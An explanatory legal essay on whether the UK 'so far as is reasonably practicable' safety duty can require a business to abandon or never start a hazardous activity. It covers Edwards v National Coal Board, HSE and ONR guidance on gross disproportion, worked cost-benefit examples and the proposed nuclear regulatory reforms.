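# Does UK "reasonably practicable" safety law ever require giving up the hazardous activity?

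## The duty to reduce risk and the question of giving up the activity

In Great Britain, an employer whose work could hurt people must protect them "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British statute on workplace safety, and recurs in many regulations made under it. Most arguments about the phrase concern how much the duty holder (the person or organisation that owes the duty) must spend on measures such as guards, training and ventilation. It is less clear whether the duty can ever require someone to give up a hazardous activity or not start it. The wording of the Act supports arguments on both sides, and the leading case, about a rockfall in a coal mine in the 1940s, does not settle the question.

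### Who owes the duty and who must prove what

Section 2(1) of the Act requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, their employees' health, safety and welfare at work. Section 3(1) protects everyone else whom the business might harm, such as customers, neighbours, passers-by and the staff of other firms. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 3* (1974), an employer must "conduct his undertaking in such a way" as to protect these people from risks to their health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. "Undertaking" means the business or enterprise. Section 3(2) puts a matching duty on self-employed people, but since October 2015 only on those whose undertakings fit a description set out in regulations.

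An employer can be in breach even if nobody has been injured. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's general workplace safety regulator, notes this in its principles for inspectors. Almost any work carries some possibility of danger, so an unqualified duty would forbid almost any work. Most cases therefore depend on what is "reasonably practicable".

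The term "undertaking" is also broad. A contractor's employee was burned at Associated Octel's site when a light bulb broke and acetone vapour exploded. The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction in 1996, holding that an independent contractor's activities could form part of the conduct of Octel's undertaking, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996). Whether they do is a question of fact in each case, as the case note *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd* records.

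Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that these duties carry criminal penalties. Yet under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". Within months, a Member of Parliament, Mr Skeet, asked the government to move this burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, replied that the section left no doubt about who bore the burden and that, as part of their duty, defendants would already have considered which means of protection were practicable (Hansard, *Health and safety breaches proof*, 1975).

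In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords decided what the prosecution must prove. It need only prove that the result required by section 2(1) or 3(1) was not achieved, and the defendant must then establish the defence. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, the prosecution must do more than assert that a state of affairs existed, but it need not identify specific breaches. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, described the duties as duties to achieve or prevent a result, according to a barristers' note, 9SJS's *Chargot Limited*.

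This arrangement gives the question about stopping some practical importance. If ceasing the activity counts as something "more" that a firm could have done, a firm on trial must prove that ceasing was not reasonably practicable. Otherwise, the firm never has to address the point.

### *Edwards v National Coal Board*

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", but the courts had already given the phrase a meaning. HSE calls the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* the key case. It was a civil claim under the Coal Mines Act 1911. Section 49 of that Act required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The owner could escape liability by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

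Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell on him and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind with what surrounds it, in this case a fossilised tree. The road was only four hundred yards long, and the owners had supported about half of it. The plaintiff argued that they should have timbered the rest. Gilles (2002) gives a full account of the litigation in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*.

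The Board answered that there had been no sign of the hidden defect. It argued that if it had to prop this road, it would face the impossible burden of propping every road in every mine, including the safe ones. The plaintiff replied that the defence covered unforeseen accidents and outside interference, and did not protect an owner who left walls unsupported to save money, so evidence about cost was inadmissible. The trial judge found for the Board. He accepted that timbering would have made the road more secure, but found that there was no special reason to timber this road and that it was not reasonably practicable to timber them all.

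All three appeal judges disagreed with that result, but they still treated cost as relevant. They followed Lord Atkin in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), where a worker had put his hand into a machine while an engineer had its guard off for repair. Lord Atkin considered the defence proved because the danger lasted only a few minutes and any other protection would have required disproportionate time, trouble and expense. In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith turned this into the test that inspectors and courts still use. He held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner avoids liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the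 greater the risk, the less weight a court should give to cost.

The judges disagreed about what to weigh. Asquith thought the comparison of risk and cost should cover all the Board's roads, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would turn up. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died and saw no reason why the owners could not have secured its whole length. Tucker looked mainly at the particular part of the particular mine but would have allowed for the owner's other obligations. The Board had taken over the nation's mines less than a year earlier, and he suggested that it might have brought evidence of a plan to secure the roads in order of priority, but it brought none. It also offered too little evidence of risk and cost for either the one road or the mines as a whole, so it lost whichever approach applied. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949]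 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a short summary by a legal advice organisation, stresses that the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting this road was reasonably practicable.

In Gilles's account of the arguments in *Edwards*, the dispute was entirely about timber, and no one proposed closing the road or leaving the coal in the ground. The case therefore supplies the test for a safety measure, but the court did not have to decide whether giving up the work could be such a measure.

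HSE draws a working rule from the case for its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The starting presumption is that the duty holder will adopt the measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would plainly be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would plainly be proportionate. A measure may therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits, though no court has fixed by how much.

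Two abbreviations recur in this field. SFAIRP stands for the statutory words "so far as is reasonably practicable", and ALARP for "as low as reasonably practicable", the phrase that engineers and risk specialists prefer. HSE considers that both call for the same set of tests, with the proviso that a formal charge must use whichever words appear in the legislation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator for nuclear sites, takes much the same line in ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors of October 2025. (Anyone tracing the duties from that guide should know that it misnumbers the duty to non-employees as section 2(2); the right reference is section 3(1).)

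### What "not doing it" can mean

If a firm cleans the upper windows of office blocks from ladders, a worried inspector might wish it would stop, which could mean several things.

The firm could avoid a task, for example by skipping a pane above a fragile glass roof and cleaning the others. Or it could still clean the windows but replace a method or a substance, for example by washing the glass from the ground with a long pole or by swapping a flammable solvent for a harmless one. Most drastically, the firm could give up the undertaking, which means it stops cleaning windows and either closes or moves into another trade.

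Safety guidance uses the word "eliminate" freely, so a duty to remove a hazard is easily confused with a duty to give up the activity. ONR expects duty holders to prefer eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. But its example of elimination is a switch to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn, which removes the hazard while the machine keeps running. Such guidance is good evidence that a duty holder may have to replace a substance, but poor evidence that anyone may have to shut down.

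The boundaries of an activity also depend on how it is described. A company that cleans floors, carpets and windows could give up high windows and lose only one task among many, but a sole trader who does nothing else would lose the whole business. The *Octel* decision makes the scope of an undertaking a question of fact, but it helps only a little here because the dispute was about whose work fell within the undertaking. The Lords did not have to decide how broadly to describe the undertaking itself.

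Stopping also differs from never starting. A firm that has cleaned the same tower for ten years would lose customers, jobs and the use of equipment it has already bought if it stopped. A firm that turns the contract down at the outset loses only the profit it hoped for. Stopping can also create new dangers, as when a crew walks away from a half-dismantled scaffold. So when risk is weighed against sacrifice, as Asquith requires, the two decisions may come out differently even where the hazard is identical. They also differ under section 3(1). Someone who has never traded has no undertaking to conduct, and it is hard to see how the duty could apply to them. An established employer considering a dangerous new line already has an undertaking and owes the duty. "Forgoing the activity" will mean either abandoning an activity or never starting it, as distinct from carrying it on more safely.

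### The argument from the wording of section 3(1)

The textual case against any duty to give up the activity starts from the words "conduct his undertaking in such a way". These words concern how an employer runs a business, and seem to presuppose that there is a business to run. Similarly, a friend told to drive in such a way as not to frighten horses could comply by staying at home, but the instruction is about how to drive.

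Other texts fit this reading. HSE confines the assessment to risks that duty holders can control, or whose consequences they can mitigate, "through the conduct of their undertaking". Section 40 refers to doing "more", which most naturally suggests adding precautions to work that continues. In *Coltness*, Lord Atkin described exposing the machinery as "the only means of effecting necessary repairs", and he weighed other forms of protection without asking whether the mine could do without the machine. HSE also tells its staff, in *ALARP "at a glance"*, that no one can eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping it. It says this to explain why some accidents will happen even when a firm has done all that the law requires, which suggests that a firm can meet the duty without stopping.

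On the opposing reading, closing the business counts as a measure even though it removes all the risk. If Lord Hope was right that the general duties are duties to achieve or prevent a result, then closure achieves that result better than any other measure could. Tucker wrote in *Edwards* of the measures necessary "to eliminate the risk", and neither he nor Asquith made an exception for drastic ones. This reading would not threaten ordinary businesses, because closure would be weighed against the risk like any other measure, and in nearly every case the loss would be so large compared with the risk that the defence would succeed.

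The Act gives this side some support. When Parliament narrowed the duty of the self-employed in 2015, it added a subsection that refers to "the type of activities carried out by the undertaking". On that wording, an undertaking is distinct from its activities, so an employer who ends one activity is still conducting the undertaking, only differently. This point has limited force, because the 2015 words define which self-employed people owe the duty and are weak evidence of what Parliament meant in 1974. A better point, perhaps, is that section 2(1), which covers the firm's own staff, does not refer to conducting an undertaking, so the narrow reading lacks its strongest textual support there. A defender of that reading can answer that section 2(1) protects employees "at work" and so presupposes work, and that it would be odd if a firm had to close to protect its cleaners but not to protect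 pedestrians below.

Gilles found that English judges applying the common law of negligence came to treat the temporary shutdown of a factory as a possible precaution when its owner could not otherwise make it safe. Negligence is a different body of law, and a temporary shutdown is much less than giving up the activity, but the finding does show that judges can weigh stopping as an option without considering it absurd.

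Both readings allow that the window-cleaning firm may have to leave the dangerous pane uncleaned or stop using ladders, since each is a way of conducting the business. They differ on whether the firm may have to give up the business itself. The hard case is a business that is very dangerous and worth little. On the narrow reading, its owner may carry on once every reasonably practicable precaution is in place, unless some other rule prevents it, such as the regulators' policy on risks they class as unacceptable. On the broad reading, the owner must also prove that giving up the business would be a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. The wording of section 3(1) does not settle which reading is correct. Even on the broad reading, the owner's chance of proving this depends on whether the value of a lost activity counts as part of the sacrifice at all, since Asquith described the sacrifice as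 one of money, time or trouble.

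## How the weighing of risk against sacrifice treats a lost activity

An owner who claims that closing a business would be a grossly disproportionate sacrifice has to weigh that sacrifice against the risk, as Asquith's test requires. HSE breaks this into assessing the risk, assessing the sacrifice and comparing the two. The owner also needs a baseline, because the risk a measure removes and the money it costs can only be measured relative to some other state of affairs. The choice of baseline largely decides whether the calculation includes giving up the activity at all.

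### The baseline

For an existing plant, HSE expects the duty holder to compare each option with the present situation, which for a working chemical plant means the plant in operation. An assessor could still list closure among the options. It would remove nearly all the risk and cost the owner whatever the plant brings in. This baseline therefore allows for closure, but only if someone includes it as an option.

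New plant has a different starting point. Before construction, the present situation is an empty field that endangers nobody. If duty holders had to start there, every design would increase the risk, however safe it was, and they would have to judge whether the plant was worth having. HSE avoids this by starting from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as one that follows existing good practice. Its reason is that when a company is building an installation, nobody can separate the cost of reducing risk from the cost of building. A company planning a fuel depot would therefore begin with a standard modern depot and consider thicker tank walls or a site further from houses. Building nothing is not the baseline, and it also fits awkwardly among the options, since HSE says the purpose of comparing them is to find out whether "further risk reduction measures" are reasonably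 practicable.

Giving up an activity usually requires the least sacrifice before it has started, yet that is when people applying the method are least likely to consider it.

Most firms never carry out the calculation. HSE thinks it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a firm does with "relevant good practice", meaning the controls that HSE accepts as sufficient for a given hazard. A firm that adopts these controls need not weigh risk against cost explicitly, though the legal duty remains. But good practice for demolishing chimneys only covers how to demolish them, so following it does not lead a firm to consider whether to leave the chimney standing.

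In novel or complex cases, ONR also wants a documented comparison of options that begins with the safest. But the model process in its guide starts by defining the problem, and if the problem is how to generate electricity at a particular site, the options will not include leaving the site empty.

### The risk that closing removes

Judged only by the risk it removes, closure looks like a strong measure. HSE asks duty holders to consider all the risks together, to neighbours as well as staff, rather than one hazard or location at a time. Closing would remove more of that total than any guard or alarm could.

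Closing a facility may not remove the risk completely or at once. ONR accepts that decommissioning a nuclear facility can temporarily raise the risk on the way to a safer end state, and it expects the owner to compare that increase with the risk of doing nothing.

Giving up an activity can also move risk onto other people. If a measure transfers the same hazard, as when a fan blows fumes out of a workshop and into the street, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit. If the measure creates a different hazard, the duty holder must control that hazard separately, and should drop the measure if the new risk would still be greater than the old one after controls. HSE's examples all involve risks from the duty holder's own precautions, such as the risk that scaffolders fall while putting up screens to protect pedestrians, and ONR excludes risks outside the duty holder's undertaking. So if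 a ferry company abandoned a rough crossing and its passengers drove round the estuary instead, the drivers' risk would probably not count against giving up the ferry, even if the road were more dangerous than the water.

### What the owner may count as sacrifice

The sacrifice consists of the costs that are necessary and sufficient to put the measure in place. HSE includes installation, operation and maintenance, and any productivity lost as a direct result, for example because a new guard slows a machine. It also counts the cost of a temporary shutdown for the work, but expects firms to limit that cost by using planned maintenance periods. A measure may be reasonably practicable during a planned shutdown even if it would not justify a shutdown of its own. HSE is here counting stopping work as a cost of a safety measure, not as a measure itself.

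ONR also counts lost profit as part of the sacrifice, and gives the example of a power station outage. An owner who extends an outage that was going to happen anyway may count only the extra loss. ONR evidently has temporary stoppages in mind, but the same reasoning would cover a permanent one. The sacrifice would then include all the profit that the plant would have earned.

Even so, the sacrifice may be smaller than the lost profit in the accounts. HSE requires duty holders to offset any benefit they gain from a measure against its cost. An owner who closes can sell the land and machinery, and an investor who never builds can invest the capital elsewhere. The sacrifice therefore seems to be only the profit beyond what the same resources could earn in another use, which could be quite small for an investor with other good projects.

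Neither regulator considers whether the duty holder can afford the measure. HSE also excludes "the financial viability of a particular project" from consideration, because it wants rich and poor firms to compete on equal terms. ONR concedes only that problems of prioritisation and of finding the means can sometimes count towards the "time" or "trouble" of a measure.

Counting lost profit while ignoring viability can be consistent, even though closing a project destroys its viability by definition. Lost profit is part of the cost of a measure, whereas viability concerns whether the owner can pay that cost and stay in business. Two firms that would each lose £1 million by taking a step make the same sacrifice, even if the loss would ruin only one of them. An ordinary safety measure can therefore be compulsory even if paying for it will put the owner out of business, which ends the activity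 without anyone having ordered the owner to give it up.

### Whether the public's loss counts

When a plant closes, its owner loses profit, employees lose wages and customers lose the product. Under ONR's guide, however, only sacrifices within the duty holder's own undertaking can be weighed against the risk. If a safety measure at one nuclear site would save or cost money at a neighbouring site with a different owner, neither operator may include the other's costs in its own case. ONR also considers that it has no lawful authority to weigh national factors such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on".

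The omitted benefits can be very large. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government set up under the economist John Fingleton, estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could generate about 12 terawatt hours a year and so avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions. The Taskforce accepts that regulators cannot take such benefits into account in individual decisions, but thinks the government should do so when it sets general policy on risk.

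Where an accident would affect people off the site, ONR usually allows clean-up costs and other social and economic harm to be counted on the risk side. A town's losses from an accident therefore help to justify a safety measure, even though its losses from closure do not count against one. This is defensible, because the Act obliges employers to protect people from their work, not to supply jobs or electricity. But if closure is a measure like any other, as the broad reading holds, an owner might have to close a barely profitable plant on which a whole region depended.

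In practice, regulators may apply the test more loosely than the guide does. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, they have sometimes relied on "trouble" to judge whether a nuclear plant should continue to operate, which would indirectly bring wider benefits into the balance. That is hard to reconcile with Asquith, who meant the mine owner's trouble. The activity has firmer protection in ONR's ability to consider the wider public interest when deciding whether to enforce the law or permit an operation. This affects how ONR responds to a breach, but the duty holder may still be in breach.

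Radiation law has a separate, direct test of whether an activity is worth doing. Under an international principle called justification, nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it produces a net benefit. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the official response to the Taskforce, describes the British version as an assessment of whether the benefit to individuals or society outweighs the possible harm to health. The general duties in the 1974 Act contain no such test, so if "reasonably practicable" has to decide whether an activity is worth doing, only the owner's costs can be weighed against the risk.

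### How much disproportion is gross

A measure can be compulsory even when the sacrifice it requires exceeds its benefit. HSE uses the term "proportion factor" for the largest ratio of sacrifice to benefit that is still not grossly disproportionate. It believes the factor should rise with the risk, but it has no formula and acknowledges that no authoritative case decides the point.

The figures specialists most often use come from John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, who suggested them at the 1980s planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he proposed about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was higher. ONR gives its inspectors the same figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes a slightly different practice, in which the factor is ten at ONR's Basic Safety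 Level, above which ONR classes a risk as unacceptable, and one at the Basic Safety Objective, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. A factor of one lets the duty holder refuse any measure whose cost exceeds its benefit, which is difficult to reconcile with HSE's view that the disproportion must always be gross.

To use a factor, an assessor needs a monetary value for preventing a death. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives £1,336,800 at 2003 prices, and twice that for a death from cancer. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives newer figures and divides the cost of accidents among those who bear it. The government's share of the cost of a workplace death is £140,900 at 2025 prices. That would be the wrong figure to use here, because it covers only financial costs to the state and leaves out the human cost to the victim and the family.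 British prices have risen by well over half since 2003, so £2 million per death is a convenient round figure and, if anything, a low one.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance every year of dying because of it. On average, the plant will kill one of them every 200 years. At £2 million per death, removing the risk is worth £10,000 a year. Each neighbour's risk is fifty times the one in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable for the public, so Locke's upper factor of ten seems appropriate. The owner must then accept a sacrifice of up to about £100,000 a year to remove the risk entirely.

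Suppose two such plants are identical except that the large one earns £3 million a year and the small one £50,000. Either owner could install a safety system that costs £60,000 a year and removes 80% of the risk, a benefit worth £8,000. In the table, closure counts as a measure, as it does on the broad reading, and its sacrifice is the plant's whole profit.

| Step | Yearly sacrifice | Yearly value of risk removed | Ratio | Compulsory at a factor of 10? | At 3? | At 1? |
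|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the large plant | £3,000,000 | £10,000 | 300 | No | No | No |
| Close the small plant | £50,000 | £10,000 | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Install the safety system at either plant | £60,000 | £8,000 | 7.5 | Yes | No | No |

With a factor of ten, the large plant stays open and installs the safety system. On the broad reading of the Act, the small plant must close, which is also cheaper than installing the system and removes more risk. On the narrow reading, which covers only how the owner runs the business, the law requires the system but not closure. Installing it turns a £50,000 profit into a £10,000 loss. The owner cannot object that the plant is no longer viable, and will probably shut it.

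These results depend on who is at risk and how they might die. If the 100 people were employees, Locke's factor would be three at most, and neither owner would have to close or install the system. If the deaths were from cancer, HSE's doubling would raise the value of removing the whole risk to £20,000 a year, and at a factor of ten an owner would have to give up at most £200,000. HSE also believes the judgement should reflect society's greater aversion to accidents that kill many people at once, so a single explosion that could kill all 100 neighbours would weigh more than separate accidents with the same average number of deaths.

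The baseline can also change the answer. A third plant has the same risk and a profit of £90,000. Compared with the present situation, closing it costs nine times what it saves, which is within the factor of ten. HSE expects duty holders to choose the option with the lowest remaining risk whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, so on the broad reading this owner must close. But if the owner had installed the safety system last year, the profit would now be £30,000 and the remaining risk would be worth £2,000 a year. Closing would then cost fifteen times what it saves, and the owner could carry on. Whether the owner must close therefore depends on whether the safety system was installed before or after the calculation. A court might well avoid that result by asking first what could make the plant safer, and only then whether closing it was worth the further loss.

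A promise to close later can also excuse an owner from acting now. ONR may accept that an improvement is not worth making at an ageing plant if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years ahead. For example, the safety system might cost £600,000 once and nothing afterwards. Over forty years it would prevent £320,000 of harm, undiscounted, and at a factor of ten the owner would have to buy it because the cost is less than ten times the benefit. Over five years it would prevent only £40,000 of harm, and the owner would not have to buy it because the cost is fifteen times the benefit.

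Real cases are less clear-cut than this example. ONR treats cost-benefit analysis as a supplement to a reasoned argument and wants assessors to test how much the result depends on uncertain inputs. Still, the example shows that, on the broad reading, the law would require closure only for activities that earn little relative to the danger they create. That probably describes few established businesses.

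### *Baker v Quantum Clothing* and the plan to replace the test

The calculation depends on the word "gross", which Lord Mance questioned in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). At paragraph 84 of the Supreme Court's judgment, he called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording and said the employer had only to show that he had done everything reasonably practicable. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, attributes the remark to the Court, but Lord Mance wrote "in my view". The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reports that some people consider the comment binding and others do not.

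The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce also argues that the case law was inconsistent well before 2011, because judges in early cases, such as Lord Atkin in *Coltness*, referred only to disproportionate precautions, not grossly disproportionate ones. It adds that other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion. Its eighth recommendation is that ministers should make regulations replacing the gross disproportion test with one of plain proportionality. Whether a measure was proportionate would depend on the nature of the hazard, how likely it was, how many people it might harm and how badly, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, and any relevant policy guidance. The last factor is whether the measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place", wholly, to some extent or in a particular way. Nail says that his firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a test that was the same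 in substance in its submission to the Taskforce.

The Chancellor accepted the principle of all the Taskforce's recommendations at the Budget in November 2025, but the UK government's response of March 2026 is unclear about what it will do on this one. In one place the government undertakes to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and in another to clarify the definition of proportionality "having regard to" the Taskforce's suggestions. It also promises that no option it pursues will reduce the protection of workers and the public. In summarising the present law, it reverses the test by saying that a measure is required provided that the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost. Taken literally, that would excuse firms from the measures that save the most lives for the least money. This is surely a slip, but a definition in regulations would have to avoid such mistakes.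 Minhinick (2026) observes in *Building our nuclear nation* that the government will not carry out every recommendation exactly as the Taskforce proposed.

Progress since then has been slow. The government planned to consult on the definition by summer 2026 and settle any changes before the end of the year, through regulations made under section 15 of the 1974 Act. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out the Taskforce's wider programme. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), written at the end of July before the Bill had appeared, suggests that the Bill may have to amend the 1974 Act or supply a new power to give the change a secure legal basis. The barristers also expect any new test to apply well beyond the nuclear industry.

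Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that by the end of September the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. An Energy Independence Bill reached the Commons in November, but the long title in the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) covers radioactive waste and not nuclear safety or the 1974 Act. Later that month, Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, still gave the end of 2027 as the target for the whole overhaul. Gross disproportion remains the test in the guidance that HSE and ONR give their inspectors.

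### Would plain proportionality make closure harder to require?

In the worked example, if "proportionate" means that a measure must be worth at least what it costs, the factor falls from 10 to 1, and the most that an owner must give up to remove the whole risk falls from £100,000 a year to £10,000. The small plant could then stay open. Its owner could also refuse the safety system, which costs 7.5 times its benefit, so the indirect pressure to close would disappear. The neighbours would still face a risk that the present test would require the owner to remove or greatly reduce.

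The new test need not be so lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants decision-makers to consider the nature and level of the risk, and a court could decide that a grave danger to the public justifies spending several times the expected benefit. Any factor below five would still allow the small plant to keep operating. But the UK government has promised not to reduce protection, and it is hard to see how it could keep that promise with a factor well below the present one.

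The wording of the Taskforce's factor about desirable activities does not limit desirability to what the owner stands to lose. A firm could therefore rely on the value of its product to customers or the country, which ONR now excludes from the balance. That would help a marginal power station far more than a marginal maker of novelty fireworks.

The same factor would also strengthen the broad reading of the Act. It covers measures that would prevent an activity altogether, and it makes that loss something for the decision-maker to weigh but not a complete answer. An owner would therefore find it harder to argue that closure falls outside the duty because the Act concerns only how a business operates. The question would be whether the activity was desirable enough to justify its risks, which might be difficult to show for a plant that was profitable but of little use to anyone except its owner.

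## What the Health and Safety Executive told inspectors about the purpose of a business

In its 2001 guidelines on weighing risk against sacrifice, HSE told inspectors that it could not reject a design "so as to prevent the undertaking proceeding" if the business needed that design to achieve its "very essence or ethos". Inspectors could only ask how to make the design's risks as low as reasonably practicable. HSE said such cases would be rare, because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways.

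This favours the narrow reading of the Act, under which the law governs how a firm runs its business, not whether it can operate at all. The owner would not have to prove that closing was a grossly disproportionate sacrifice, because closing would not be one of the measures weighed against the risk. The small plant with a £50,000 profit could then stay open if it had no safer way of making its product.

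### From choosing a design to stopping the work

A company planning a hazardous installation first compares whole concepts, such as storing a chemical on site or making it as needed, and later compares valves and pipes. The law requires some companies to submit a safety case, a written argument that the installation will be safe. HSE then assesses the proposed design. If the design does not reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, HSE may reject the safety case, ask the company to consider a different design or use its enforcement powers to prevent further work.

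An inspector who uses these powers can stop a project, at least for a time. But the inspector judges the design partly by comparing it with good practice and other possible designs, and the company can usually propose one of those designs instead. If no safer design would serve the company's purpose, the only alternative left for comparison is not building at all. The essence passage covers this case, in which HSE would let the project go ahead and argue only about precautions.

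An inspector therefore has to know what a design is for as well as how dangerous it is. HSE calls the reason for choosing it "a relevant factor" in deciding what is reasonably practicable. HSE may also have to accept a process that uses intrinsically more dangerous components if only those components will provide products essential to the undertaking. The company would need to show both that the product is essential and that no safer component will make it. Even then, HSE says only that it "may" have to accept the process, which is weaker than saying that it could not reject a design.

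HSE says it based the guidelines on court decisions, but it cites no case for the essence passage. One possible source is *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates* (1996), a High Court case about whether zoo keepers could enter a tiger enclosure. The zoo wanted social contact between keepers and animals, and the court held that the Act concerns how people do their work, not what work they may do. The word "ethos" fits what the zoo was defending, but the connection between the case and HSE's passage is a guess.

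### Whether "do not proceed" is among the options

HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, a companion document on design, describes how a company can choose an option. The company starts with the safest one "within the range of practicable solutions" and adopts it unless it can show that doing so is not reasonably practicable. If it can show that, it considers the next safest, and continues until it reaches an option it has no good reason to refuse. Companies have no explicit general duty to record the options they considered, but HSE finds it difficult to see how a company could justify its choice without referring to the ones it discarded.

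Nothing in the guidance suggests that HSE expects the designer of a refinery or a fairground ride to begin by proving that abandoning the project would be a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. Every such designer would have to do this if "do not build" were on the list, because it would nearly always come first. HSE includes in "design" the different means of producing an end product, which assumes that the product will be made. It also expects a new facility to be no riskier than the best existing practice for "comparable functions", which assumes that something will be built to perform a function.

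In its October 2025 guide, ONR likewise starts from the safest option, and the flowchart of its model process includes an outcome marked "All Options Rejected". The team then seems to go back and reconsider its requirements and constraints. It might well conclude that the project is not worth pursuing, but the guide contains no instruction to consider that. Elsewhere in the guide, ONR expects an operator to stop running an ageing facility if the risks are intolerable and there is a safer alternative. That expectation comes from ONR's policy on unacceptable risks, not from its method for comparing options.

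The same gap appears in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation. One of its eight fundamental principles requires companies to optimise protection to provide the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable. None addresses whether the facility should exist. ONR took the principles from a wider set published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, keeping only what fell within the document's remit. It did not keep the requirement that a practice do more good than harm.

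HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular on major chemical hazards that has since been withdrawn, comes closer to mentioning closure. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations.) Under the circular, operators must ask what more they could do to reduce the risks, and then why they have not done it. According to the circular, only in a minority of cases will there be nothing further to do "without shutting the plant down completely". It does not require an operator in that position to explain why the plant is still open.

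These omissions are weak evidence, because the documents are mostly for people assessing a design that someone already wants to build, so there was little reason to discuss abandoning it. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which covers the nuclear industry, distinguishes the legal duty from eliminating risk "at any cost". This does little to settle the question, since supporters of the broad reading can agree. They would require closure only when its cost was not grossly disproportionate.

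HSE also often has the least power before a project starts, when giving it up would cost the company least. For major hazard facilities, before a company has selected a concept, HSE describes the basis for intervening as "generally Advice". Where no specific legislation applies, inspectors may be unable to stop a design that seriously worries them. They can only try to persuade the company to reconsider, by warning of the enforcement problems it may face when the facility opens. Nuclear projects are an exception, because nobody may install a reactor without a licence from ONR.

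### One glue factory, described in three ways

HSE does not define the "essence" of a business, and the result can depend entirely on how someone describes it. Suppose a company plans a factory to make fast-drying glue for shoe repairers. The glue contains a flammable solvent, and an explosion could kill workers and nearby residents. A water-based glue would remove most of the danger but would dry more slowly.

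If the essence of the business is making this particular solvent-based glue, no design without the solvent can achieve it, so under HSE's guidance inspectors could not reject the solvent. The company could go on making the glue, but inspectors could ask for smaller tanks, better ventilation and electrical equipment that does not give off sparks. The company would have to provide these unless the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

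If the essence of the business is making glue, the company could make a water-based glue instead. HSE could reject the solvent-based design, and the company would have to switch unless it could show that switching was a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. It could count as part of that sacrifice the profit it would lose from customers who insist on a fast-drying product. The company could still make glue, but it might have to give up the product it had planned to sell.

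If the essence of the business is making a profit, the company does not need to make glue, because it could print cardboard boxes or rent out the building as a warehouse. The essence passage would then not protect the company, and HSE could in principle reject every design for a glue factory. Almost no business would qualify for protection, because there is nearly always another way to make money. HSE can hardly have meant this, since it thought that a few businesses would qualify.

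A company that wants to keep its product therefore has a reason to describe the essence of its business narrowly. "Making glue" is probably the most natural of the three descriptions, and it fits HSE's remark that most businesses have several options. But many similar descriptions are possible, such as making fast-drying glue, making glue for shoes, or supplying whatever holds a sole to a shoe. The last would make stitching an alternative too. A company that develops AI models could face the same difficulty, since its purpose could be described as releasing one particular model or as supplying useful AI services.

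The passage also seems to treat specialists more leniently than large firms. A chemical group with two hundred products could stop making solvent-based glue and still have a business, but a firm that makes nothing else would lose its whole business. If "the business" means the entire company, HSE could reject the group's design but not the specialist's, even though the neighbours of both factories face the same risk of explosion. That is hard to reconcile with HSE's aim of holding firms of all sizes to the same standard. HSE could avoid the problem by treating each product line as a separate business, but then far more designs would be essential to some "business", and the protected cases would no longer be rare.

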